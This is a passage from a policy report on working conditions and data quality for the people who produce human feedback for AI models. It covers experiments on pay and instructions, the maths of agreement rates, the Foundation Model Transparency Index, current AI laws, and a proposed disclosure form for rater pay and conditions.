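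If this is accurate, Outlier can already work out how long people spend reading instructions, waiting for tasks and working beyond the paid time. A disclosure law could require platforms to publish averages of this unpaid time for each project. The law would need careful drafting, because a platform could use it to justify the surveillance that the workers object to. Start and stop times, which workers could check and correct, would be enough to calculate the averages.

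## Experiments on working conditions and the quality of human feedback

Start and stop times could show how much unpaid work raters do, but may not show whether their ratings are accurate. To learn what improves accuracy, researchers randomly assign workers different pay, instructions or checks, then compare their answers with known correct ones. Most of these experiments use simple tasks such as labelling images, because people often disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better.

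### Pay

Mason and Watts (2009) ran two experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and found that higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. The better-paid workers also believed their work was worth more, so the extra money did not motivate them further. The pay scheme mattered more than the amount. Paying workers for completing a set amount of work (a quota) produced better work for less money than paying them for each item (a piece rate).

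Workers may already take enough care to avoid a penalty. *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (2026), which reports an experiment with people typing sentences, notes that a rejected assignment damages an online worker's reputation. Even someone on a fixed wage therefore has a reason to meet a minimum standard. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), people who knew that nobody would check their image labels were 7.2% less accurate than people who knew nothing about the purpose of the task. Telling workers that the task was meaningful brought no large improvement.

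Bonuses for accuracy have had mixed results. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) summarises an experiment in which Horton, Chen and Shaw compared many schemes. Workers without an incentive averaged 2.08 correct answers, and the two best schemes added almost half an answer. One of these penalised workers for disagreeing with others. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Slivkins and colleagues also found that bonuses improved quality on some tasks.

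Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, asked 307 people to judge whether 100 building entrances were accessible to wheelchair users. Some could earn £3 on top of their basic £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct. The bonus raised average accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1% and the time spent on each image by 27%. The bonus made a clear difference only for people with detailed instructions, perhaps because extra effort helps little when nobody has explained what counts as a correct answer.

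Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, found no such gain. They asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, and offered half of them a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect. It may have been too small or have seemed out of reach, but Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already doing their best on a hard task.

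These experiments are a weak test of the GlobalLogic raters' claim that products get worse when employees suffer. No trial seems to have varied pay for comparing chatbot answers. Several existing trials set the pay after people had signed up, so they cannot show whether a better wage would attract more skilled people or keep experienced ones. The wheelchair task also took less than five minutes on average, which is too short to show how months of low pay or unpaid waiting affect concentration.

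### Time per task

Spending longer on a task does not reliably improve the answer. In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), workers labelled the actions in short videos, and some also had to describe each video in about 20 words so that they would watch more carefully. The extra task raised the time per video from 1.5 to 2.1 minutes. The share of actions that workers found fell from 54.2% to 53.2%, and the share of their labels that were correct rose from 87.1% to 88.3%, but neither change was significant.

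*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of tweets. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under nine by the sixth batch. But the three spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy, though slower workers did somewhat better after the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other differences.

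None of this shows that deadlines are harmless. Someone who needs 30 minutes to check a medical answer and gets 15 has to skip some of the checking, unlike someone who needs only nine seconds for a tweet. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. Experiments that impose deadlines on people rating chatbot answers would provide stronger evidence, but they seem to be scarce.

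### Instructions

In the wheelchair experiment, clear instructions improved accuracy much more than the bonus did. One group read only that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Another had rules that banned steps, allowed a doorstep of up to two centimetres and required a handrail on any ramp. The first group judged 74.9% of images correctly and the second 85.6%. A third group, whose rules left out details such as the handrail, reached only 76.8%.

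The experiment probably overstates how much the rules improved people's judgement, because a researcher used the same rules to decide the correct answers. Someone with the vague instructions lost a point for accepting a ramp without a handrail, even if a wheelchair user could manage it. But human feedback works in much the same way, since the developer's guidelines define what counts as a good answer. An outsider who has not seen the guidelines can therefore learn little from an accuracy figure.

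Highly paid experts need clear instructions too. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that handle both images and text, offered experts $250 an hour and still struggled to get them to agree. Agreement improved when the experts were asked to concentrate on major errors and omissions.

The wording of a question can also change which option people prefer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed people pairs of short routes in a driving game. One route might have earned more points so far, while the other showed better decisions. Training people to judge by one of these standards shifted their choices towards it, and in some settings changing only the question also shifted them. Reward models trained on these different choices could therefore differ even if the people had the same goals. The training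 people received did not always carry over to a new game, possibly because applying it there was too tiring.

Conflicting instructions can also spoil training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to pick up irrelevant cues such as text formatting. Models trained on verified data collected under clear guidelines did substantially better.

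### Selecting and checking workers

A qualification test can improve data more than most bonuses do. For *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* (2017), workers clicked on the outermost points of objects in photographs, and software turned the clicks into boxes. The boxes overlapped the correct ones by an average of 75.4% without a qualification test, 85.7% with one, and 87.1% when further quality control was added. The test may have taught workers the task as well as screening out careless ones.

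But the TechEquity and AWU-CWA survey found that vendors often don't pay workers for taking such tests. A developer could therefore truthfully report a rigorous selection process that improved its data but made its raters worse off.

Expertise matters most on tasks where effort alone is not enough. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants caught 82% of simple errors, such as confused digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the accounting rules. Attitudes to AI also mattered, though vendors rarely measure them. Participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it, because they overlooked fewer of its mistakes.

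Once people have started work, a vendor can check them with golden questions, which are items with known answers hidden among the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tried this with 90 people comparing AI answers. They also tried obvious checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. The hidden questions separated careful raters from careless ones better than the obvious checks. The experiment did not test whether tying a bonus to the questions would make raters more careful.

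Liu and colleagues also work out how raters would respond to such a bonus. A rater who knows there is a pass mark can save effort by doing just enough to pass, so extra checks help less than they would if effort were fixed. Uncertainty about the pass-or-fail result would then shrink exponentially with the number of questions, n, but with a strategic rater it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from ten questions to 100 therefore reduces it by a factor of about 4.5.

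Liu and colleagues select as golden questions the items on which an existing reward model is most confident, and suggest that experts then filter them. If the reward model has learned to favour long answers and the experts miss this bias, a rater who sensibly prefers a short answer could fail the check. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose checking whether each rater's own judgements are consistent, because people's preferences differ too much for comparison with an expert to work well.

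Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that self-consistency has limits too. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be perfectly consistent, even if the developer meant "emotionally supportive". Still, inconsistency seems worth measuring. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

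### What raters reward and who they are

Even careful raters can favour answers for reasons other than quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that people tend to choose longer answers and answers that match the user's beliefs, and that training greatly amplifies a slight preference for length. Two methods for correcting this afterwards made reward models less sensitive to length but worse at predicting people's choices overall. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, warns that visitors may favour longer or more confident answers of similar quality, though it does not measure how often this happens.

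The evidence that people prefer flattering answers is more mixed than is often assumed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to measure how much the answers in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

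| Collection | Who chose | Gap overall | Gap when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers imagining that they had written the request | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public comparison website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries, in a study of diverse values | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

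Much of the preference for agreement occurred where the user was right, so agreement was appropriate. The last column is more worrying, and the collections differ sharply on it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the difference to who the raters were, what examples they saw and what they were asked to do. All three varied between the collections, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most.

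Small gaps can still affect training. Excluding ties, the crowd workers preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.36 points in the usual reward model. A chatbot can gain that lead on every answer by agreeing a little more.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested whether the choice of raters changes a model. They collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany on answers to gender-related prompts, then trained separate versions of seven models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings gave answers that scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about five points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'.

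How Ali and colleagues handled disagreement between raters had a larger effect than the raters' gender. Toxicity fell by 24.2 points when the team kept every rating, by 15.8 when it used the majority's rating and by 3.9 when it kept only the unanimous cases. Raters disagreed on about 85% of answers, so the unanimous set was probably much smaller, which may partly explain the smaller reduction. A developer that disclosed its raters' backgrounds but not how it resolved their disagreements would leave out the more important fact.

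Other studies found that demographics mattered little. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people chose the better action in a series of everyday scenarios, and their choices were similar across demographic groups. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports that attitudes related to the task matter more than demographics. Familiarity with chatbots may not matter much either. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that it made no detectable difference to how well people's ratings matched their stated priorities.

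### What an agreement rate can show

Suppose two workers choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Each worker is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the expected agreement rate is p² + (1 − p)². If a third such worker joins them, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

| Accuracy of each worker | Agreement rate | Accuracy of a majority of three |
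|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 65% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 84% |
| 90% | 82% | 97% |

An outsider can also estimate workers' accuracy from how often they agree. If workers are right more often than not, an agreement rate of A implies an accuracy of (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2. In *TaP* (2025), a study of preference data, human raters agreed almost 80% of the time, compared with 60% to 75% elsewhere. On these assumptions, 80% agreement implies 89% accuracy, and 60% to 75% agreement implies 72% to 85% accuracy.

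The calculation cannot show why workers make mistakes. A rater who is right 75% of the time may be working carefully on hard questions, or may be guessing on three items in eight and getting 90% of the rest right. Better instructions might help in the first case, and a longer deadline in the second.

The calculation also fails if workers make the same mistakes. One table in the experiment by Beck and colleagues contained a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with emissions accounting, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Two participants chosen at random would agree about that table 67% of the time. From that rate of agreement, the formula would give an accuracy of 79%, when the true accuracy was 21%. A majority vote of three participants would be right only 11% of the time, so adding workers would make the result worse.

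An average agreement rate can hide items on which most workers make the same mistake. Workers might be right 90% of the time on four-fifths of all comparisons, while on the remaining fifth a confident but false answer fools each of them 90% of the time. Two workers would then agree 82% of the time on both kinds of item. An outsider would infer from this rate that each worker is right 90% of the time and a majority of three 97%, but the true figures would be 74% and 78%.

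Working conditions could cause raters to make the same errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress may change what raters reward. These changes would tend to cancel out if stress affected raters differently, but people at one vendor may share the same deadlines and distressing material, and could all drift in the same direction. Such a shared drift would be the strongest link between welfare and data quality, and an agreement rate would not reveal it. So far this is a hypothesis without data, and most public evidence on stress comes from content moderators rather than people comparing chatbot answers.

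Penalties for disagreement could also distort a published agreement rate. The penalty that Horton, Chen and Shaw tested helped workers find correct answers, but on a disputed question it would encourage raters to guess what their colleagues will choose. The rate would then partly measure how well they guess.

### Workers' use of AI tools

Some human feedback may come from language models. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts and estimated from their keystrokes and the style of the text that 33% to 46% had used a language model. The share may be lower for other work, because summarising is unusually easy to hand over to a model, but improvements in models since then may have raised it. Model use is also harder to detect when a rater only picks one of two answers, because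 there is no text to analyse. Tracking keystrokes would mean more of the surveillance that noyb is challenging at Outlier.

A vendor that checks quality by comparing workers' labels with one another would probably have trouble noticing that one of them was using a chatbot. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 labelling studies with AI models and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, they scored 0.61 with each other, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with people. On the other seven, people scored 0.28 with each other, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 with people.

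If many workers secretly relied on AI models, unusually high agreement might be a clue. In *TaP*, AI models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. If raters used such models, the formula would put each rater's accuracy at about 95%, although their answers would no longer be independent.

The models could also add their own biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that AI judges preferred flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer that pays for human judgement partly to limit flattery could end up with more of it.

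AI help does not always harm the data. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023), people who corrected a computer's grammatical analysis worked faster and agreed with each other more than people who started from scratch, with no loss of quality. But the design of the task matters. When Beck and colleagues required people to enter the correct figure each time they marked one as wrong, they marked fewer. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, so overall accuracy changed little.

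### Which facts outsiders could use

Some facts that a disclosure law could require are much more informative about the data than others. The table sorts them by the evidence from these experiments.

| Published fact | Use for judging the data | Use for judging working conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and how the developer resolves disagreements | High, because they determine what the model learns | Some, such as warnings about distressing material |
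| Expertise and selection tests | High for specialised tasks | Some, if the report states whether tests are paid |
| Use of AI tools | High, because shared tools can cause shared errors | Low, though monitoring it may intrude on workers |
| Agreement rate before discussion | Moderate, because it misses shared errors | Low |
| Time per item | Moderate, mainly for spotting impossible speeds | High, because it helps to reveal real hourly pay |
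| Pay scheme | Some, because bonuses and quotas can affect accuracy | High |
| Hourly pay, including unpaid time | Low on present evidence | High |
| Notice periods and contract length | Largely untested | High |

Time per item is most useful when it is very short or very long. At 250 words a minute, reading two 500-word answers takes four minutes. If the median rater spent 90 seconds on such a pair, most raters could not have read both in full. A median of eight minutes would be more reassuring, but it would not show whether raters had checked any facts.

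Developers should report agreement rates among raters separately for each kind of task, since an average can combine easy grammar questions with hard medical ones. They should also report raters' accuracy on hidden questions whose answers independent experts have confirmed, because this can expose errors that all the raters share.

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 labelling tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. Reporting improved over time, and papers frequently described recruitment, expertise and the amount of work. But they often omitted training, pay and agreement values, especially when the purpose was to evaluate a model. Kunilovskaya and colleagues count pay among the details readers need to judge whether the labels are valid. On that ground, the experiments support publishing training and agreement more strongly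 than publishing pay. The case for publishing pay rests mainly on what it reveals about how workers live.

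## What AI developers disclose now and what a new duty would add

Commercial developers rarely disclose more about labellers' pay than academic researchers do. The most systematic record of what developers publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have produced since 2023. Foundation models are the large, general-purpose models behind chatbots and similar products.

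### How the Transparency Index scores companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies on how they build, test and distribute their main model. It used 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on another six from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that declined to take part. One company explained that it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another that its team was too busy.

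Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies then saw their draft scores and could correct or add to their answers, which raised the average by almost ten points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. A score therefore partly reflects how much effort a company put into the exercise.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average score of 41, down from 58 in 2024, but these figures overstate the decline. The researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, and those four averaged 21.5, while the nine returning companies averaged about 49. Participation is clearer evidence of growing reluctance to disclose. In 2024, 74% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, compared with 30% in 2025.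 The December 2025 edition was still the newest on the project's website in July 2026.

### What companies reported about human feedback workers

Three of the 100 indicators concern new data that people produced for the model. A company earns one point for naming its five largest sources of such data, one for describing the instructions it gave, and one for describing the workers' pay, location and protections.

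| Company | Sources | Instructions | Pay, location and protections | What the company reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | Yes | Yes | It acquired no new human data |
| AI21 Labs | Yes | Yes | Yes | It uses an in-house team in Israel |
| Writer | No | Yes | Yes | It does not know the conditions of outside workers |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | No | No | No | Nothing that earned a point on acquiring data |

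The other seven companies scored low on data acquisition, a group of 12 indicators that includes these three. OpenAI earned one of the 12 points, so it met at most one of the three. Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek earned two points each, Anthropic earned three, and Google and Meta earned four each. Those points could also come from disclosures about web crawling, licensed data or model-generated data.

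None of the three companies that earned the point for pay, location and protections described what an outsourced worker earns. IBM wrote that it "did not acquire net new human-generated data", and the scorers gave it all three points because there was nothing to describe. But IBM also licenses data from a company it calls Scale, probably Scale AI. If that data included human labels, the three indicators would not cover the workers who made them, because IBM licensed existing data instead of commissioning it. IBM also trained its model on text from other companies' models, which were probably trained on human feedback.

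AI21 Labs' *AI21 Transparency Report* gives its data team's pay as $60,000 to $150,000 a year. It mentions benefits but no specific labour protections, yet it still earned the point for labour protections. According to the report, evaluators rate answers for bias, toxicity, false information, consistency and accuracy, rewrite poor answers, and compare each new version of the model with the old one. This is a summary rather than the actual guidelines, but it would help an outsider judge the data. AI21 also uses outside organisations to test its models, but the indicators cover only data for building a model. A report can therefore get full marks while leaving out people who produce oversight data purely for testing.

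Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, gave the most revealing answers. It told annotators to aim for "neutrality, accuracy, and task relevance" and had some of them rank answers by helpfulness, accuracy and fit with what the user wanted. Those who worked on financial data needed to know accounting. Writer said they came from providers similar to Upwork but did not name the providers. On pay and protections, it wrote that it was "not aware of their data labor practices". It still earned the point because, under the scoring rules, a company can get credit for saying that it does not know.

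Writer also reports 20 million pairs of alignment data, which is used to shape a model's behaviour. If people had compared every pair at one minute each, it would have taken them about 333,000 hours, or 167 years of full-time work. Models may have produced many of the judgements, but Writer does not give the human share, so readers cannot tell whether the company has a few dozen annotators or several thousand.

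A voluntary index can reasonably reward companies for admitting what they do not know. Putting the same rule in a law would recreate the problem that Kalkanci and Plambeck identified, because a developer could comply without asking its vendors what they pay workers.

The scoring notes give a sample answer in which a developer's only outside vendor pays workers in Kenya 15,000 shillings a month. That is half the lowest basic pay in the Teleperformance contracts that former moderators obtained, but the answer would earn the point because the Index measures disclosure, not working conditions. Companies need to list only countries with at least a quarter of the workers, so a company whose raters were spread evenly over five countries would not have to list any. Because the indicators cover only the five largest sources by volume, a company could also leave out a small team of doctors whose judgements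 determine how its model handles medical emergencies.

Earlier editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index had a separate indicator for wages (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*). In 2024, human labour was one of the areas where companies disclosed the most new information, but much of this was companies clarifying that they did not use such labour. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and campaign groups, found in 2026 that model providers had published no research on worker abuse or on how they source labour.

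Publicity alone seems unlikely to change this. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the bottom but gain little from reaching the top.

### What AI laws already require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using an official template. The summary covers every stage of training, so it should include human feedback. But the template sorts data by origin, into categories such as public datasets, licensed material, crawled websites and users' conversations. This helps copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work. The template does not require developers to disclose who rated the model's answers, what they earned or how much time they had.

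Regulators can learn more than the public can. Developers generally have to keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office that explains how they obtained and selected their data. A documentation form in the EU's voluntary code of practice also covers the methods and resources they used to annotate the data. An official could reasonably interpret "resources" to include the number of raters and their qualifications, but probably not their notice periods. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the EU's AI Act requires a description of labelling procedures where relevant.

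California's training data law has applied since January 2026. Developers of generative AI must disclose online the sources or owners of their datasets, whether they bought or licensed the data, and how they cleaned it. If a dataset has labels, they must describe the types of labels, but they don't have to describe the people who applied them. For a set of medical ratings, a developer could accurately write that each label shows which of two answers a rater preferred, even if no rater had any medical training.

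Amending these rules may be the quickest way to get better information about oversight data. The European Commission could probably add questions about raters' selection and instructions to its template without changing the Act. Questions about pay would be harder to justify, because the summary is about the content of the training data. The part of a disclosure duty that covers labour would probably need its own legal basis.

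### The proposal from Aapti and GIZ

The Aapti Institute's 2026 report for GIZ makes the most detailed recent case for new rules on labour. Aapti interviewed 38 experts and held online consultations on Africa, Southeast Asia and South Asia. Participants in all three consultations described very low pay, untreated psychological harm and intrusive monitoring, but they disagreed about what to do first. Those in the African consultation wanted rules that apply across borders. Those in the Southeast Asian consultation wanted their governments to add labour protections to national AI strategies and warned against copying solutions from rich countries. In the South Asian consultation, the priority was for the law to recognise data workers at all.

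Participants in all three regions knew little about the EU's due diligence directive and similar laws. This is a problem for any law that relies on workers or unions to use published information. A Kenyan rater cannot challenge a false pay figure in a European register without knowing that the register exists.

Aapti argues that existing supply chain laws fit data work badly because governments designed them for goods. An inspector can trace a shirt to a factory and visit it, but a rater may work at home for a subcontractor. The evidence of mistreatment is in task logs, pay rates and records of rejected work, which none of the laws requires companies to disclose. Aapti also objects that the laws ignore self-employed workers. That is too sweeping, because the EU directive protects them, although it may not cover a small vendor.

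Under the proposed remedy, governments in rich countries would make developers disclose their vendors, pay figures, and how much distressing material workers see. Aapti also proposes independent audits, with fines and exclusion from public contracts for companies that break the rules.

The interviews are good evidence of what organisers and researchers think would help, but weaker evidence about cost. Of the 38 experts, 24 agreed to let Aapti publish their names, and none of those 24 gave an AI developer or labelling vendor as their affiliation. Aapti also doesn't specify how companies should calculate the pay figures, and whether the figures are useful could depend on the method.

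### A specimen form

A standard form would settle such choices in advance. In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues propose regular reports for AI developers, based on those that social media companies publish. The form below applies the idea to human feedback. A developer would complete one for each vendor and country every year. All the entries are invented.

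| Topic | Public entry | For the regulator only |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Vendor A, 600 raters in the US; Agency B supplies 200 of them | Contracts, including the hourly fee the developer pays |
| Work | Comparing and rewriting medical answers, for training and safety tests | Project names and dates |
| Real hourly pay | Median $11.25; one rater in ten earns less than $9 | Each rater's pay and hours, with a code in place of a name |
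| Pay against local standards | 155% of the federal minimum wage; 50% of a $22.50 living wage | Source of the living wage figure |
| Unpaid time | 25% of all hours, mostly waiting for tasks | Start and stop times, with raters' corrections |
| Distressing material | 5% of hours; limit of one hour a day; paid counselling | Complaints and sick leave |
| Security | Two of nine projects ended early, with three days' notice; 40 suspensions, 15 of them overturned | Reasons for each suspension and any pay withheld |
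| Selection | Nursing or medical qualification; paid two-hour test | Test questions and pass rates |
| Instructions | Summary, including how the developer settles disagreements | Full guidelines and the date of each change |
| Quality | 71% agreement before discussion; 83% accuracy on items that outside experts checked | Sample of items for rechecking |
| AI tools | Allowed for finding sources, banned for choosing answers | Results of checks |
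| Not yet known | Unpaid hours at Agency B, due by June | What the developer has done to find out |

Real hourly pay is total pay divided by all the hours a job takes, including unpaid training, tests and waiting. A rater who earns $15 an hour for six hours and waits unpaid for two more gets $90 for eight hours, or $11.25 an hour. A vendor that reported only the contractual rate would overstate real hourly pay by a third.

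The form uses the median because a few specialists can distort an average. If nine raters earn $11.25 an hour and a lawyer earns $300, the average is about $40, which none of them earns, while the median is $11.25.

Waiting time is hard to measure for crowd workers. Oskarina Fuentes, the Venezuelan labeller in Colombia, works for five platforms. If she waited for tasks on all five at once, each could record the same unpaid hour, so one hour of waiting would be reported as five. One solution is to publish pay both with and without waiting time. Regulators could then survey a sample of workers to estimate how much of the waiting overlaps.

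The last row replaces the Index's reward for not knowing a figure with a deadline for obtaining one. A developer could admit in the first year that it had no figure, but would face a fine if it still had none the next year and could not show that it had seriously tried to get one.

### Secrets, privacy and cost

Developers would probably object first that the form reveals trade secrets. The vendor list could help competitors recruit the same specialists, and detailed guidelines could show them how a company gets good answers. Publishing the full safety guidelines might also help people find requests the raters had not considered.

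These concerns justify keeping the full guidelines and the developer's fees confidential, but not the whole form. Writer and AI21 Labs published useful summaries of their instructions, and IBM named four companies that license data to it. AI21 said its contracts prohibit it from naming its data suppliers, so a law would have to override such clauses for the form's public fields. The law should also list what companies may keep secret. As GIZ notes, the German law exempts business and trade secrets from reporting. A developer could use such a broad exemption to withhold almost anything about its vendors.

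Delaying publication of vendors' names by six months would make the list less useful to competitors, but it would be too late to help someone like Katya, whose project ended after two days. The law could instead give every worker an immediate right to know which developer the work is for, and let developers publish vendors' names later. Some workers would leak the information, but developers would still have more protection than if they published the list at once.

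Disclosure could also reveal private information about workers. If a vendor employs three Icelandic speakers and publishes their average pay, any two of them can together work out what the third earns. A statistical office would normally combine such a small group with others, and the form could require each pay figure to cover at least 20 people. The regulator would receive individual records with codes instead of names, but these can still identify someone who works unusual hours, so it should have to keep them secure and delete them after a fixed period.

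A small vendor may not have anyone to complete a form like this. If six customers each send it a different questionnaire that takes 40 hours, it will spend 240 hours a year answering them. With a standard form, it could do the work once and send everyone the same labour figures. Developers should pay for that time, since they buy the data and are usually much richer than the vendor.

The duty should fall on developers that spend more than a set amount on human feedback, perhaps $5 million a year. This would cover a rich developer with few employees and leave out a bank that buys a few thousand ratings. Exempting small vendors completely would be a mistake, because a developer could divide a large project among 20 of them. Small vendors could instead report only pay, hours and numbers of workers.

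### How companies could game the form

Developers could most easily avoid the duty by calling the work something else. IBM's report shows that much depends on whether data counts as licensed or new. The AI company Writer lists people who checked machine-generated data under a heading about synthetic data. A law would need to cover anyone whose judgements train or test the model, including people who check machine output and people who labelled data before the developer licensed it.

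A vendor could also make its figures look better without improving working conditions. If it logged raters out whenever tasks ran short, its records would show no waiting time, though the raters would still be at home refreshing the page. It could reject more completed work and leave the hours spent on it out of the calculation, so the rules should count those hours as working time.

Workers could catch much of this themselves if each payslip showed real hourly pay. Someone who spent eight hours on a project and saw only six on the payslip could report the difference. One complaint might be a mistake, but 50 similar ones about the same vendor would give the regulator good reason to ask for the vendor's logs. This would work only if workers could complain in their own language without losing their accounts.

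The data fields also need safeguards. A developer could raise its agreement rate by asking easier questions, so the regulator should choose which items outside experts recheck. It should also keep each year's results so it can spot sudden jumps in agreement, which may occur when workers use the same chatbot.

### Keeping buyers in poor countries

The most serious objection is that buyers might stop hiring workers in poor countries. The conflict minerals law and the early German exits show that this can happen. It has also happened without any disclosure law in content moderation, a related trade. According to GIZ, when moderators in Kenya organised for better conditions, Meta moved the work to Ghana and left more than 180 people without recourse.

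A disclosure duty that applied to human feedback from every country would reduce one incentive for developers to leave a particular country. Under the American minerals rule, a company could avoid most of the effort of complying by buying minerals from outside central Africa. Under the broader duty, a developer that moved its rating work from Nairobi to Manila would still have to complete the same form.

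Low wages could still cause embarrassment. A headline about raters earning $2.50 an hour would probably attract more attention than one about raters earning $11.25, even if the first group were better paid by local standards. The form therefore compares pay with local standards. Appen's employees in Imus, for example, earned 133% of the legal minimum but only 65% of the living wage figure that Fairwork used. A reader who saw both percentages would understand that the pay was legal but low, without comparing it with American wages.

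The form could also show when a developer has left a country by recording how many workers lost a project, how much notice they had and what the developer paid them. A developer could still leave, but a campaigner who had demanded better pay in Kenya could see whether the developer had raised pay or moved the work.

### Labour rules and independent inspection

Governments could also regulate the work directly. If the law required vendors to pay raters for tests and waiting time, raters would not have to rely on an investor or journalist reading a disclosure form. Such a law would sometimes be easier to enforce than a disclosure duty, since an inspector would only need to show that a vendor had not paid.

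Such rules mainly protect people in the countries that adopt them. The EU's platform work directive covers platform work done in the EU, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It requires platforms to give written reasons when software helps them decide to suspend an account. Countries must also give people who work through intermediaries the same level of protection as those who deal directly with the platform. The directive may help an Outlier worker in Austria, but it will not help one in India.

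Countries that compete for outsourcing may hesitate to impose similar costs. Kenyan courts let moderators sue Meta despite its objection that the courts lacked jurisdiction. But GIZ describes Kenyan legislation from 2024 intended to protect technology companies from liability for their subcontractors' working conditions. A disclosure duty in the developer's home country would still apply if the worker's government weakened its labour law.

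International standards could reduce this competition. In 2025, the International Labour Organization decided to prepare a binding convention and a non-binding recommendation on platform work, and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. The drafts covered pay, safety, automated management and account suspensions. An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and normally takes effect a year after the second ratification, so data workers cannot yet rely on the new standard in court. It could also leave out raters in ordinary outsourcing offices, because it focuses on platforms. Those raters would depend on other labour law.

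Independent inspection does not require a country to change its employment law first. The principles behind Fairwork (2025) came from a consultation with governments, companies, unions and researchers, so vendors and workers may accept them more readily than one developer's own standard. But Fairwork itself sees poor results as evidence that regulation must compel change. Its assessments also depend on a vendor's cooperation, while a public inspectorate could enter without the vendor's permission.

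An inspection scheme should publish separate results for pay, safety and contracts. GIZ criticises the B Corp certificate, which companies have used to show that they meet social and environmental standards, because a company needed only 80 of 200 points overall and could offset poor treatment of workers with good environmental practices. B Lab, which issues the certificate, has since announced minimum standards in each area, starting in 2026. A score that combined the quality of a vendor's data with its treatment of workers would have the same weakness, since a vendor with accurate ratings could score well even if it didn't pay workers for training.

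The garment industry offers a more demanding model. After the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013, clothing brands and unions signed a legally binding agreement on fire and building safety. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published their findings. The brands also agreed to keep ordering from Bangladesh at similar volumes for at least two years, as long as the business remained viable and the factories met the brands' terms. A similar agreement for human feedback labour could commit developers to keep buying from a vendor while it fixed problems, which disclosure alone cannot do.

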